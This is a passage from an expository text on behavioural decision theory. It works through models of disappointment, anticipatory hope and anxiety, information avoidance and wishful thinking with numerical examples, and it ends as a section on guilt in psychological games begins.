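Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller sum y otherwise. Its average prize is px + (1−p)y. If x comes up, the person is (1−p)(x − y) above the average, and feels elation worth e for each unit. If y comes up, she is p(x − y) below the average, and feels disappointment worth d for each unit. Multiply each feeling by its probability and subtract:

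p × e(1−p)(x − y) − (1−p) × d × p(x − y) = (e − d)p(1−p)(x − y).

The whole gamble is therefore worth

px + (1−p)y + (e − d)p(1−p)(x − y).

An even chance of 100 or nothing has an average of 50. If e = 0.2 and d = 0.6, winning brings 100 plus elation of 10, and losing brings 0 minus disappointment of 30, so the gamble is worth (110 − 30)/2 = 40. The formula gives the same answer: 50 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 100 = 40.

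Bell suggested that a person might swap an even chance of 2,000 dollars for a sure 950 dollars just to avoid the possibility of disappointment. In the formula, she does so if d exceeds e by more than 0.1, even if every extra dollar is worth the same to her.

A gap of 0.4 between d and e also produces the Allais pattern. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, state the model in utility instead of money and for any number of outcomes. With the utilities used so far (0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 1.15 for 5 million), the risky option in the first pair has an average utility of 1.005. Its expected shortfall from that average is 0.0145, counting outcomes above the average as zero. Its value is therefore 1.005 − 0.4 × 0.0145 = 0.9992, just below the safe option's 1. In the second pair, the riskier option is worth 0.0736 and the safer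 one 0.0708.

The formula's weakness is that p(1−p) is the same for a 10 per cent chance as for a 90 per cent chance. In the example, the person values a 10 per cent chance of 100 at 6.4 and a 90 per cent chance at 86.4, each 3.6 below its expected value. If d is larger than e, she undervalues every chance of winning and would never overpay for a lottery ticket. If d exceeds e by more than 1, a small chance of a prize is worth less to her than no chance, which violates stochastic dominance.

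### Loomes and Sugden: disappointment that grows faster than the shortfall

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, use choiceless utility again. The benchmark is its average over the gamble's outcomes. If c is the choiceless utility of an outcome, the person's utility when it occurs is

c + D(c − average c),

and the gamble's value is the average of these utilities. The function D is zero at zero and rises with its argument. Elation and disappointment are mirror images, so D(−h) = −D(h).

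If D is a straight line, the feelings cancel out, because deviations from an average add up to zero. As with regret, only curvature changes choices. Loomes and Sugden make D convex for positive values and concave for negative ones, so doubling a result's distance from the average more than doubles the elation or disappointment.

For the even chance of 100 or nothing, the elation at winning exactly offsets the disappointment at losing. The gamble is worth its average, 50 if choiceless utility is money, whatever the shape of D. At other probabilities the two feelings don't balance. Let D(h) = h² for positive h, and let the prize have a choiceless utility of 1. A chance p of winning it is then worth

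p + p(1−p)(1−2p).

A 10 per cent chance is worth 0.172 and a 90 per cent chance is worth 0.828. Someone with the 10 per cent chance would be only slightly disappointed to lose and very pleased to win, while someone with the 90 per cent chance would be very disappointed to lose.

The same D produces the Allais pattern. In the first pair, a person who takes the risky option and draws ball 100 ends up 1.005 below its average. This disappointment lowers the option's value to 0.997, compared with 1 for the safe option. In the second pair, winning nothing is only about 0.1 below the average of either option, and the risky option is worth 0.210 and the safe one 0.186. Each value depends only on the option's own prizes and probabilities, so the pattern appears whether one ball decides both options or each option has its own urn.

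### Gul: the gamble's own value as benchmark

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds a single number, β, to expected utility. The benchmark is v, the value of the gamble itself. Outcomes with a utility below v are disappointing, and their probabilities count 1 + β times. A positive β means that the person is averse to disappointment, and with β = 0 the theory is expected utility. For a chance p of x and otherwise y, the value is

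v = [p × u(x) + (1+β)(1−p) × u(y)] / [p + (1+β)(1−p)].

If utility equals money in the even chance of 100 or nothing, and β = 1 so that losing counts double, then v = (0.5 × 100 + 2 × 0.5 × 0)/(0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 33.3. The person judges the result against 33.3, the sure sum she finds as good as the gamble, rather than against the average of 50.

With more than two outcomes, v has to be consistent with the list of outcomes that it makes disappointing. In the first Allais pair, suppose that only "nothing" disappoints. Then the risky option's v is 1.005/1.01, or 0.995. Winning 1 million, with a utility of 1, is indeed above that, so the supposition holds. These are the values for β = 1:

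| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 1.005/1.01 = 0.995 |
| Second pair | 0.11/1.89 = 0.0582 | 0.115/1.90 = 0.0605 |

This is the Allais pattern, and with these utilities every β above 0.5 produces it. In the first pair, one option never disappoints and the other disappoints on one ball in a hundred. The extra weight on that ball lowers the risky option's value by about 0.01, more than its lead of 0.005. In the second pair, the options disappoint on 89 and 90 balls, so the extra weight affects them almost equally.

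Gul derived the formula by weakening the independence axiom. In his theory, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery preserves the preference between them if they are equally likely to disappoint and the mixing does not change which outcomes disappoint. That condition fails in the Allais choices. A certain million never disappoints, while the lottery l, which pays 5 million with probability 10/11, disappoints one time in eleven. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, identify two parts of independence that Gul's theory keeps:

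- **Betweenness.** If two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is exactly as good as either.
- **Negative certainty independence.** If β is positive and a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum, it remains so after both are mixed with the same third lottery.

The second condition means that mixing can remove the special appeal of certainty but cannot create it. A disappointment-averse person may therefore show the Allais pattern, but never its reverse, choosing the risky option in the first pair and the safe one in the second.

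The simplicity of Gul's theory has made it attractive. Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, think economists neglected Bell's model and Loomes and Sugden's because, unlike Gul's theory, they had no axioms. They offer axioms for a wider family that includes Loomes and Sugden's model, by requiring independence only among gambles with the same average utility. *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices* argues that a generalised version of Gul's theory can account for the equity-premium puzzle, the fact that shares have out-earned safe bonds by far more than their risk seems to justify.

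But a single β is probably too simple. *Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method* (Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, 2007) reanalysed choices by 40 economics students in France. The experimenter had first found a series of sums separated by equal steps in utility, and then what chance of winning the largest sum each student considered exactly as good as a smaller sum for certain. Each answer gives a value of β, and under Gul's theory all of a student's values should be the same. Instead they rose with the chance of winning. The share of students with a positive β rose from 37.5 per cent at the lowest chance to 97.5 per cent at the highest. In a second study, in which 51 students in Spain compared medical treatments offering different numbers of years of life, the share rose from 4 to 91 per cent.

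Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt find this intuitive, since people who have little chance of success don't count on it. Of the models they compared, only Loomes and Sugden's predicts it. In the example above, with D(h) = h², the person overvalues a 10 per cent chance and undervalues a 90 per cent chance, so Gul's β is negative at 10 per cent and positive at 90 per cent. But the support is indirect, because the method was not designed to measure D.

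### Expectiles and the worst case

Gul's v appears on both sides of its own definition, which makes the theory awkward to apply and to interpret. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, a paper first posted in 2025, show that v is a quantity that econometricians have used since 1987. For a gamble, v is the number at which

average amount by which utility exceeds v = (1+β) × average amount by which it falls short of v.

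For the coin toss with β = 1, utility exceeds 33.3 by 66.7 half the time, so the average excess is 33.3. It falls short by 33.3 half the time, so the average shortfall is 16.7, and twice that is 33.3. With β = 0, the two sides balance at the ordinary average. For other values of β, statisticians call the balancing number an expectile.

Expectiles also solve an estimation problem. The average is the single number that minimises the mean squared error when someone uses it to predict a random quantity. If errors count 1 + β times when the result falls below the prediction, the best prediction is the expectile. Econometricians call this method asymmetric least squares. For the coin toss, the task is to minimise

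0.5(100 − v)² + 2 × 0.5 × v²,

and the solution is again 33.3. A person who behaves as Gul describes therefore values a gamble as if she were predicting its utility and minded disappointing errors more than pleasant ones.

A third description involves no disappointment. Suppose the person distrusts the stated probabilities and imagines that an opponent may pick any one event and multiply its odds by 1 + β. She values each gamble by its expected utility under the worst such change. If she bets on heads in a fair toss and β = 1, the opponent raises the odds of tails from 1:1 to 2:1, so heads has a probability of 1/3 and the gamble is worth 33.3. In the first Allais pair, the opponent doubles the odds of ball 100. Bellini and colleagues prove that this worst case equals Gul's v for every gamble and every β of zero or more. Choices that fit Gul's theory are therefore equally good evidence of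 disappointment and of caution about probabilities.

They also prove a result about learning. Suppose a rat repeatedly presses a button for a random amount of juice, and adjusts its estimate of the button's value a little after each press. If it adjusts 1 + β times as strongly after a bad surprise as after a good one, and the adjustments shrink suitably over time, its estimate converges to the expectile. Such values could therefore arise through learning, without anyone solving an equation.

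The new version extends Gul's theory from money to outcomes of any kind, such as a rejected novel or an injury before a marathon. It uses Savage's states and replaces Gul's axiom with one about hedging. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and W disappoints in exactly the same states as X. Then averaging W with Y is at least as good as averaging W with X, because Y may do well when W disappoints.

The theory also implies a simple test. For any two prizes, a gamble between them should be as good as an outcome whose utility is halfway between theirs when the chance of the better prize is (1+β)/(2+β). For β = 1, this chance is 2/3.

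### Kőszegi and Rabin: every possible outcome as a benchmark

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 and 2007 that people compare what they get with the whole range of outcomes they expected. In the version that Masatlioglu and Raymond analyse, the person commits herself long before she learns the result, as when buying insurance, so that the gamble she chose has time to become her expectation. Its value is

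the average of u(x) + the average of μ(u(x) − u(y)),

where x is what she gets and y is a second, independent draw from the same gamble. The function μ(z) is z for gains and λz for losses. With λ above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please.

Delquié and Cillo (2006), in *Disappointment without prior expectation*, independently arrived at the same form. They dropped the assumption that a person has one definite expectation, and assumed instead that she can feel disappointed about any better outcome she failed to get.

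For a gamble with two outcomes, the second average is (1 − λ)p(1−p)(u(x) − u(y)), which is Bell's term with e = 1 and d = λ. With λ = 1.4 and utility equal to money, the coin toss is again worth 40. With three or more outcomes, the models differ. Masatlioglu and Raymond prove that the only preferences Kőszegi and Rabin's model shares with either Gul's model or the version of Bell's model given above are expected-utility preferences.

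One difference between them is how they value mixtures of gambles. With λ = 1.4, a sure 40 and the coin toss for 100 are equally good. If a second coin decides which of the two she gets, she may end up with 100, 40 or nothing, and the mixture is worth only 37.5, because she could miss more outcomes. In Gul's theory, mixing two equally good gambles never changes their value.

Masatlioglu and Raymond also show that, when λ is between 1 and 2, the model predicts the same choices as one in which the person feels neither elation nor disappointment but gives too much weight to bad outcomes. Gul's theory can likewise be matched by a model with distorted probabilities.

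When μ consists of two straight lines, the model also implies too much caution about large stakes. Suppose a person becomes less cautious as she gets richer and, over a wide range of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110, whatever other gambles she already holds. Under the model, she must then also refuse a gamble with a 99.46 per cent chance of winning almost 100,000 and a 0.54 per cent chance of losing 20,000. To avoid this, μ has to be curved.

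### Regret and disappointment in one formula

Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, combine the two emotions. The utility of an outcome x becomes

u(x) − k_R × g_R(shortfall from the best option in this state) − k_D × g_D(shortfall from this option's best outcome),

with both shortfalls measured in utility. The constants k_R and k_D set the strength of regret and disappointment. Both benchmarks are the best result possible, so there is no rejoicing or elation.

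Whether a result disappoints can depend on the choice of benchmark. One example is a gamble that pays 100, 40 or nothing with equal chances, where utility equals money.

| Model | Benchmark | What a result of 40 brings |
|---|---|---|
| Bell; Loomes and Sugden | the average, 46.7 | disappointment |
| Gul, with β = 1 | the gamble's value, 35 | elation |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | 100, 40 and 0 | a loss against 100, a gain against 0 |
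| Laciana and Weber | the best outcome, 100 | disappointment |

Laciana and Weber asked what shape g_R and g_D must have to give the Allais pattern. Consider disappointment alone, with the utilities used above. In the first pair, the risky option falls short of its best outcome by 0.15 on 89 balls and by 1.15 on one, while the safe option never does. In the second pair, the safe option falls short by 1 on 89 balls and the risky one by 1.15 on 90. Write down the two preferences as inequalities and add them, and everything cancels except

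g_D(1.15) < g_D(1) + g_D(0.15).

For regret alone, the same steps lead to the opposite condition, g_R(1.15) > g_R(1) + g_R(0.15), which Q had to meet in regret theory. This condition also depends on how the options' prizes are paired, and Laciana and Weber assume that in the second pair the two options never win on the same ball.

So as the shortfall grows, regret must increase at a growing rate and disappointment at a declining rate. Laciana and Weber present this as a prediction that experiments could test, but they knew of no data that did so.

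The prediction about disappointment depends heavily on the benchmark. In the first Allais pair, a person who takes the risky option wins a million on 89 balls out of 100, and she is disappointed each time if she compares it with the five million she might have won. These many small disappointments turn her against the risky option, whereas Allais's own explanation was the 1 per cent risk of getting nothing. With the average as benchmark, the D(h) = h² example gives the same choices, but with disappointment that accelerates as the shortfall grows. Laciana and Weber say that disappointment slows down in Loomes and Sugden's function, as in their own model. According to Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, however, that function is concave only for shortfalls, where its argument is negative, and concavity there means that disappointment accelerates.

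## Hope and anxiety: utility from beliefs about the future

People feel hope, dread and anxiety while they are still waiting for an outcome, unlike regret and disappointment, which they feel afterwards. Two patients may both turn out to be healthy, but the one who had a 60 per cent risk of illness will have spent a worse month waiting than the one who had a 5 per cent risk. A theory that includes such feelings needs belief-dependent utility, meaning utility that depends on what a person believes as well as on what happens.

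### Caplin and Leahy: expected utility over mental states

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, kept the expected-utility formula but applied it to mental states instead of physical prizes. Their model has two periods. In the first, the person makes a choice and waits. In the second, she learns the outcome. The theory has three steps:

- Describe each option by what it gives her now and by the lottery over what she will get later.
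- Specify the mental state that this produces while she waits, such as a level of anxiety, and the state that each outcome produces when it arrives.
- Apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lotteries over these mental states.

In the simplest case, the value of an option is

u₁(state while waiting) + the average of u₂(state once the outcome is known).

The first term depends on the whole lottery, and doubling the chance of winning does not necessarily double the hope. So independence can fail for lotteries over money, although it holds for lotteries over mental states.

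Caplin and Leahy used an investor's portfolio to show how anticipation could affect asset prices. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, an investor's utility in the second period equals her wealth. While she waits, anxiety lowers her utility by 50 times the standard deviation of her future wealth (its typical distance from the average) divided by the average. She owns shares that will pay 120 or 80 with equal chances. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so anxiety lowers her utility by 10.

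If she adds a bond that is certain to pay 100, the average rises to 200 and the standard deviation stays at 20. Her loss from anxiety falls from 10 to 5, so the bond is worth 105 to her. If she instead doubles her shares, the average and the standard deviation both double, her loss from anxiety stays at 10, and the extra shares are worth only 100. She would pay more for the bond, although the bond and the extra shares each pay 100 on average. If all investors felt like this, shares would earn about 5 per cent more than bonds.

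This is a possible answer to the equity-premium puzzle. Her utility for wealth is a straight line, so the premium comes entirely from the worry of holding shares. It would disappear if she learned the return at the moment she bought them. (She may also abandon a plan that she made partly to stay calm, because her past anxiety no longer matters once the waiting is over.)

On the web page *Anticipatory Utility*, Caplin recalls that many theorists thought it was against the rules to model forces such as fear, which affect ordinary choices only indirectly. He replied that the same argument would rule out utility and beliefs. This is a fair answer in principle, but a practical difficulty remains. The theory puts no limit on how lotteries produce feelings, so a modeller has to find separate evidence for that step.

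### Whether a person wants the news

Suppose a woman may have an incurable disease that will not show for ten years. A test would tell her whether she has it, but nothing she could do would change the outcome. In standard expected utility theory, the test has no value to her. If her utility also depends on the hope she feels in the meantime, the test can affect it.

Let f(p) be the value of a patient's hope while she waits, where p is her probability of being healthy. Suppose that f(p) = √p and that p is 0.25 before any test. Not knowing is then worth √0.25 = 0.5. If she takes the test, p becomes 1 with a 25 per cent chance and 0 with a 75 per cent chance, so learning is worth 0.25 on average and she refuses the test. If f(p) = p² instead, not knowing is worth only 0.0625, and she takes the test.

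| Value of hope | Not knowing | Learning, on average |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p² | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

A test replaces one belief with several possible beliefs that have the same average. This makes someone worse off if their f is concave, meaning that it flattens as p rises, and better off if it is convex. The same holds for a weaker test that gives only partial news. Such a test might move p from 0.25 to either 0.5 or 0 with equal chances. If f is the square root, the expected value is 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 from full news and 0.5 from no news.

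If the news would also help her plan, she weighs that benefit against the lost hope. With the square-root function, she takes the full test only if the better plans are worth more than 0.25.

The curve may also be convex at low probabilities and concave at high ones. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, a woman with a 25 per cent chance of being healthy wants the test, since the test is worth 0.25 and not knowing is worth only 0.16. A woman with a 75 per cent chance refuses it, since the test is worth 0.75 and not knowing is worth 0.84.

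Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, a lecture, gives one reason why the curve might bend. He lets utility depend on pairs of a belief and a final state. If the woman turns out to be healthy, her total utility is αp + (1 − α), so α is the weight of the hope she had along the way. If she turns out to be ill, her utility is βp, since it was still better to have lived in hope. Averaging over the two states gives

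Δp² + (1 − Δ)p, where Δ = α − β.

She wants information if Δ is positive, that is, if hope adds more to her utility when she is healthy than when she is ill. A better test makes her more hopeful in the first case and less hopeful in the second. For example, with α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and even odds of being healthy, her expected utility is 0.4 if she doesn't know and 0.5 if she has full information. If α and β are swapped, not knowing gives her 0.6 and full information still gives her 0.5.

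Caplin thinks it is more natural to give hope the same weight in both cases, because a person feels it before she knows which case she is in. The curvature must then come from the feeling function f itself. He suggests that in medicine people can often live with uncertainty but not with certain bad news, which makes f concave.

### Kreps and Porteus: early and late news without feelings

The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus had already modelled a taste for early or late news in 1978, without naming any emotion. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person wins a prize next month. Someone can toss the coin today or on the day of the prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats the two as the same lottery. Kreps and Porteus dropped that assumption and gave the person a function W, which converts the value of her future prospects into value today. If the prize is worth 1 and losing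 is worth 0, then

- the early toss is worth ½W(1) + ½W(0), and
- the late toss is worth W(½).

She prefers the early toss if W is convex and the late one if W is concave. The algebra is the same as for the medical test, with W in place of f. But W describes only her preferences about timing, so a person who hates suspense and a person who likes things settled may have the same W.

One advantage of this restraint is that nobody needs to know what she feels. Another is that her preferences at different dates are consistent, so she never departs from her own plan. But W cannot explain why the same person wants exam results early and medical results late. In laboratory experiments people have often preferred early news, even when it was useless to them, but in some situations they clearly prefer to wait. Caplin and Leahy can say that exams and diseases produce different feelings, but they then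 have to show that this is true.

### Brunnermeier and Parker: beliefs that feel good

All these models assume that a person's beliefs are accurate given what she knows. But if hope is pleasant, she has a reason to hold pleasant beliefs. George Akerlof and William Dickens made this point in 1982 about workers in dangerous jobs, who may come to believe their jobs are safe and then not buy safety equipment.

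Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, turned the idea into a theory of how biased beliefs should be. In the two-period case, the person invests in the first period and spends the proceeds in the second. Her well-being is

½ × her expected utility according to her own beliefs + ½ × her expected utility according to the true probabilities.

The first half of the total is the pleasure the investor gets from looking forward, and the second is what she gets on average. Both depend on her investment, which she chooses according to her own beliefs. "Optimal expectations" are the beliefs that maximize this total. If her beliefs are accurate, the two halves are equal and her investment is the best one available.

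A small amount of optimism always helps when the outlook favours one side. Suppose that overestimating the chance of success by b adds pleasure worth 0.2b, and that the resulting bad decisions reduce utility by b². A bias of 0.01 then adds 0.002 of pleasure and loses only 0.0001, because decisions near the best one are almost as good. The net gain is largest at a bias of 0.1, where the pleasure is 0.02 and the loss is 0.01, and it falls to zero at 0.2. So people should be most biased when mistakes do little harm and the future matters a great deal to them.

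Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people become optimistic automatically, without deciding to or being aware of it. A person may think that a paper will be easy to write, and then consider the matter more carefully if she has to promise a date. Her optimism also has limits. She can exaggerate her chance of winning a lottery only if the lottery exists and she holds a ticket.

This makes long shots attractive. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that, if utility has no upper bound, the person will buy an asset that loses money on average if its possible gain is large and unlikely enough, even when its mean and variance are held fixed. Gollier's regret model also predicts a taste for lottery tickets, but there the buyer wants to avoid a large regret, whereas here she enjoys the hope of winning.

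The theory also predicts that identical people will come to disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a 75 per cent chance of paying 1.2 and a 25 per cent chance of paying 0.4, so it pays 1 on average. If everyone had accurate beliefs, its price would be 1 and nobody would hold it, since a bond pays 1 for certain. With optimal expectations, the price is 0.986. At that price, 78 per cent of people think the chance of the good result is 82 per cent, and they invest 19 per cent of their wealth in the asset. The other 22 per cent think the chance is 38 per cent and bet against the asset. Neither group's belief is accurate, and both groups have the same well-being.

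Because the asset is cheaper, its average return is 1.4 percentage points higher than it would be with accurate beliefs. Caplin and Leahy's investors also earn a premium on risky assets, but they earn it because holding those assets is worrying. In this example, the price is low because at a price of 1 people would rather bet against the asset, whose bad result is rare but large.

### Gollier and Muermann: hope now, disappointment later

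Gollier and Muermann (2009), in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, make two objections to this theory. It predicts that people facing given prices take more risk than they would under expected utility theory, yet many households own no shares. It also implies that people may prefer to have fewer options, because a person with only one possible action cannot make a bad decision and so loses nothing by believing that the best outcome is certain.

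In their own model, disappointment limits optimism instead of bad decisions. Bell's theory took the expected prize as given. Gollier and Muermann let the person choose an anticipated payoff y, anywhere between the worst and best possible payoffs. Her utility when she gets c is U(c, y), which rises with c and falls with y. The value of the gamble is the largest value, over all choices of y, of

k × U(y, y) + the average of U(c, y).

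The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to y, and k measures how much this pleasure matters. The average uses the true probabilities.

For example, let U(c, y) equal c, minus (y − c)²/100 if the result falls short of y. For an even chance of 100 or nothing, the total is

ky + 50 − 0.5 × y²/100,

which is largest at y = 100k. With k = 0.25 she anticipates 25. The hope is worth 6.25, and the risk of disappointment costs 3.125, so the gamble is worth 53.125. If the chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, she anticipates 62.5.

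This person is still cautious. If she takes 50 for certain, she can look forward to all of it without risking disappointment, and the total is 0.25 × 50 + 50 = 62.5. She would give up the gamble for a sure 42.5.

A longer wait gives her more time to dream, so k is larger and she expects more. As the result comes closer, k shrinks and she lowers her expectations. Gollier and Muermann cite experiments in which people lowered their expectations when the result was close in time and important to them. They also cite a study of recreational basketball players in which the more overconfident shooters enjoyed their results less on average.

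In this model, the value of a gamble depends only on that gamble, not on which others were available. The model can produce the Allais pattern if the person becomes more risk-averse as the payoff she anticipates, y, rises, but neither k nor the shape of U is measured independently. Many different beliefs lead to the same y, so the model predicts how good a result she looks forward to but not which probabilities she would report.

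### Attention and curiosity

The models above do not explain why people want answers to questions that don't affect them. They also don't account for people who hold a frightening belief but hardly think about it. In *Information Gaps*, Golman and Loewenstein (2018) make utility depend on a person's beliefs and on the attention the person gives them. An information gap is a specific question that the person is aware of but cannot answer.

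In their formula, each question contributes

attention × (average value of the possible answers − uncertainty about the answer).

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the person is sure and largest when all answers are equally likely. For a trivia question, no answer is better than another, so only the uncertainty matters. Curiosity is the wish to remove that uncertainty by finding the answer.

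Suppose a medical test has a 25 per cent chance of bad news, worth −4, and good news is worth 0. The average is −1 and the entropy is 0.56. If the person gives the question an attention of 0.2, not knowing is worth 0.2 × (−1 − 0.56) = −0.31. If learning the result would raise her attention to 0.5, whatever the result, learning is worth 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so she avoids the test. If her attention was already 0.5, not knowing is worth −0.78, and she takes the test. The average value is linear in the probability, so her wish to avoid the test comes only from the extra attention.

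*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2022) uses this framework to separate three reasons people want information: it helps them make decisions, satisfies their curiosity, and lets them dwell on good news. People who expect bad news may instead avoid information so they can ignore the subject.

Attention also affects whether frightening people makes them act. Caplin considers a preventive measure that lowers a person's risk of an illness but reminds her of it. Suppose fear equals attention times risk times the seriousness of the illness. If prevention cuts the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, it reduces her fear unless her attention to the illness at least doubles. If it cuts the risk only from 20 to 18 per cent, an increase in attention of just over 11 per cent makes her more afraid than before. In that case, a more alarming campaign discourages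 her from acting. Health campaigns may therefore need to show that the remedy works before they stress the danger.

### Genetic testing for Huntington disease

The blood test for Huntington disease comes close to the hypothetical test above. Huntington is an incurable inherited disease of the nervous system that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A person with one affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene, and since 1993 the test has been able to show whether they do.

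Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada for about ten years. All were at risk of Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined. They had an interview and a neurological examination roughly every nine months. The laboratory charged 200 to 300 dollars for a test, and the total was perhaps twice that with the required consultations. About 7 per cent of the participants took the test, and about 5 per cent did so before showing any symptoms.

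This low rate alone would not show that people enjoy their hopes, since many people also put off sensible financial decisions. But the study had three further findings:

- **Who took the test.** Testing was most common among people whom the examiners thought almost certain to have the disease.
- **Beliefs.** Untested people were too optimistic. As their actual risk rose towards 100 per cent, their average estimate rose only from about 40 to just over 50 per cent. Even among those with unmistakable signs, 11 per cent said that there was no chance they carried the gene.
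- **Behaviour.** People who knew that they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew that they did not. Untested people generally retired, divorced and changed their finances like people who were sure that they were healthy.

Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a version of optimal expectations. An untested person can believe what she likes but must then act on that belief, while a tested person must believe the result. Suppose that health gives a utility of 1 and illness 0, that planning for the wrong outcome lowers utility by 0.5, and that anticipation has a weight of 0.4. If the risk of illness is p, an untested person who believes that she is healthy gets 0.4 from anticipation and an expected (1 − p) − 0.5p later. A tested person gets an expected total of 1.4 × (1 − p). The test therefore raises expected utility by 0.1p, which is 0.05 at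 a risk of 50 per cent. Without anticipation, the gain at that risk would be 0.25.

At a risk of 80 per cent the test is worth 0.08, because planning for a healthy life is more likely to be a mistake. A cost or inconvenience of 0.06 would deter the first person but not the second, which reproduces the rise in testing with risk. If anticipation had a weight of 0.5 or more, nobody would take the test.

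The model fits the behaviour better than it fits the beliefs. In this example, it implies that people feel certain they are healthy until their risk passes 80 per cent, but people with few symptoms put their risk at about 40 per cent on average. A hope curve that bends both ways, like 3p² − 2p³, also makes testing rise with risk, without biased beliefs. But that curve cannot explain why people with obvious symptoms put their risk near 50 per cent.

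Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way to explain, without anxiety, why people seek or avoid news. The explanation assumes that people seek pleasant surprises and avoid unpleasant ones. A person's expected surprise is the true value of her situation minus her estimate of it. If she is too optimistic, news will on average be worse than she thinks, so she avoids it, and if she is too pessimistic, she seeks it. Gershman uses pessimism to explain why pigeons chose an uncertain reward over a certain one only when a coloured light told them early whether the reward was coming.

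The Huntington data count against the simplest form of this account. The people with the clearest signs of the disease had the most unrealistic estimates of their risk, so the test was likely to give them the worst surprise, but they took it most often.

### Wishful thinking under threat

The Huntington study cannot show why its participants were optimistic, because nobody varied their reasons for optimism. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues varied such reasons in laboratory and online experiments in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). In each round, participants saw one of two patterns and said which one it was. One pattern meant a one-in-three chance of getting an electric shock or losing money within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock or the loss, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so the best strategy was to answer as accurately as possible.

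The experimenters changed which pattern was dangerous between blocks of rounds. If people see what they hope to see, they should identify a pattern less accurately when it is the dangerous one. The experimenters measured wishful thinking as the gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns, in percentage points.

| Participants | Threat | Task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | mild electric shock | direction of a tilted pattern | 4.1 |
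| 221 | losing £0.10 or £5 | direction of a tilted pattern | 16.5 |
| 426 | losing £1 | overall direction of eight tilted patterns | 4.3 |
| 407 | losing £1 | majority colour among 100 dots | 8.5 |

Averaged over all 1,114 people, accuracy was 78.1 per cent for safe patterns and 69.8 per cent for dangerous ones. In all four experiments, the gap was larger when the pattern was harder to identify.

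These experiments also test the trade-off at the centre of optimal expectations. Engelmann and colleagues write down a model in which wishful thinking equals

2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

Here σ is the person's proneness to anxiety, q the chance of the shock if the dangerous pattern appears, Z how bad the shock is, M the bonus for accuracy, and λ the difficulty of deceiving oneself, which is greater for clear patterns. Wishful thinking should therefore decrease with the bonus and increase with the threat.

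Bonuses up to 200 times larger made people concentrate harder and take longer, but did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 raised reported anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change wishful thinking. A larger bonus reduced it only in the task with dots, and only among people who sometimes counted them. Those people had found better evidence, which left less room for error.

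Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit, which depends on how clear the evidence is, and not at all beyond it. They keep Brunnermeier and Parker's idea that people believe what feels good, but drop the trade-off between a belief's pleasure and its harm, which made that theory precise.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one of the patterns appeared. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the other pattern appeared, so both groups faced the same possible earnings. The first group reported more anxiety and the second more excitement. In the first group, people were about 14 points less accurate when the pattern brought a loss. The effect reversed in the second group, where people were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain.

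The evidence is better for anxiety than for hope. Part of the reversal may be insurance. Someone who says she saw the pattern without a gain will win the accuracy bonus if she is right, which makes up a little for the missing £0.50. Participants who described themselves as fond of risk showed little or no reversal, as this explanation predicts. Earlier experiments on wishful thinking had almost all used gains, and their results were mixed. In one, people were optimistic in only one of three tasks.

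## Guilt and anger: utility that depends on other people's beliefs

The models of hope and anxiety use only a person's beliefs about her own future, but guilt and anger also involve what other people believe. Someone who lets a friend down feels worse the more the friend was counting on her, and someone who feels cheated cares whether the other person meant it.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, illustrate this with a traveller who takes a taxi in a foreign country. She has an amount M in her wallet and tips t, and the driver expects τ. If the tip falls short of τ, her utility is

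M − t − θ(τ − t),

and otherwise it is M − t. The number θ measures her sensitivity to guilt. With 20 in her wallet, a driver who expects 5 and θ = 1.5, a tip of 5 is worth 15 to her, while a tip of 3 is worth 17 − 3 = 14. Whenever θ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects.

Ordinary game theory can't represent this, because it assigns each player a utility for every way the game can end, and beliefs matter only for predicting what the others will do. The driver makes no move, so the traveller has nothing to predict, yet her best tip still depends on what he expects. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed psychological games, in which utility can depend on what happens and on beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. From 2007, Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory and applied it to particular emotions.

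### Psychological equilibrium

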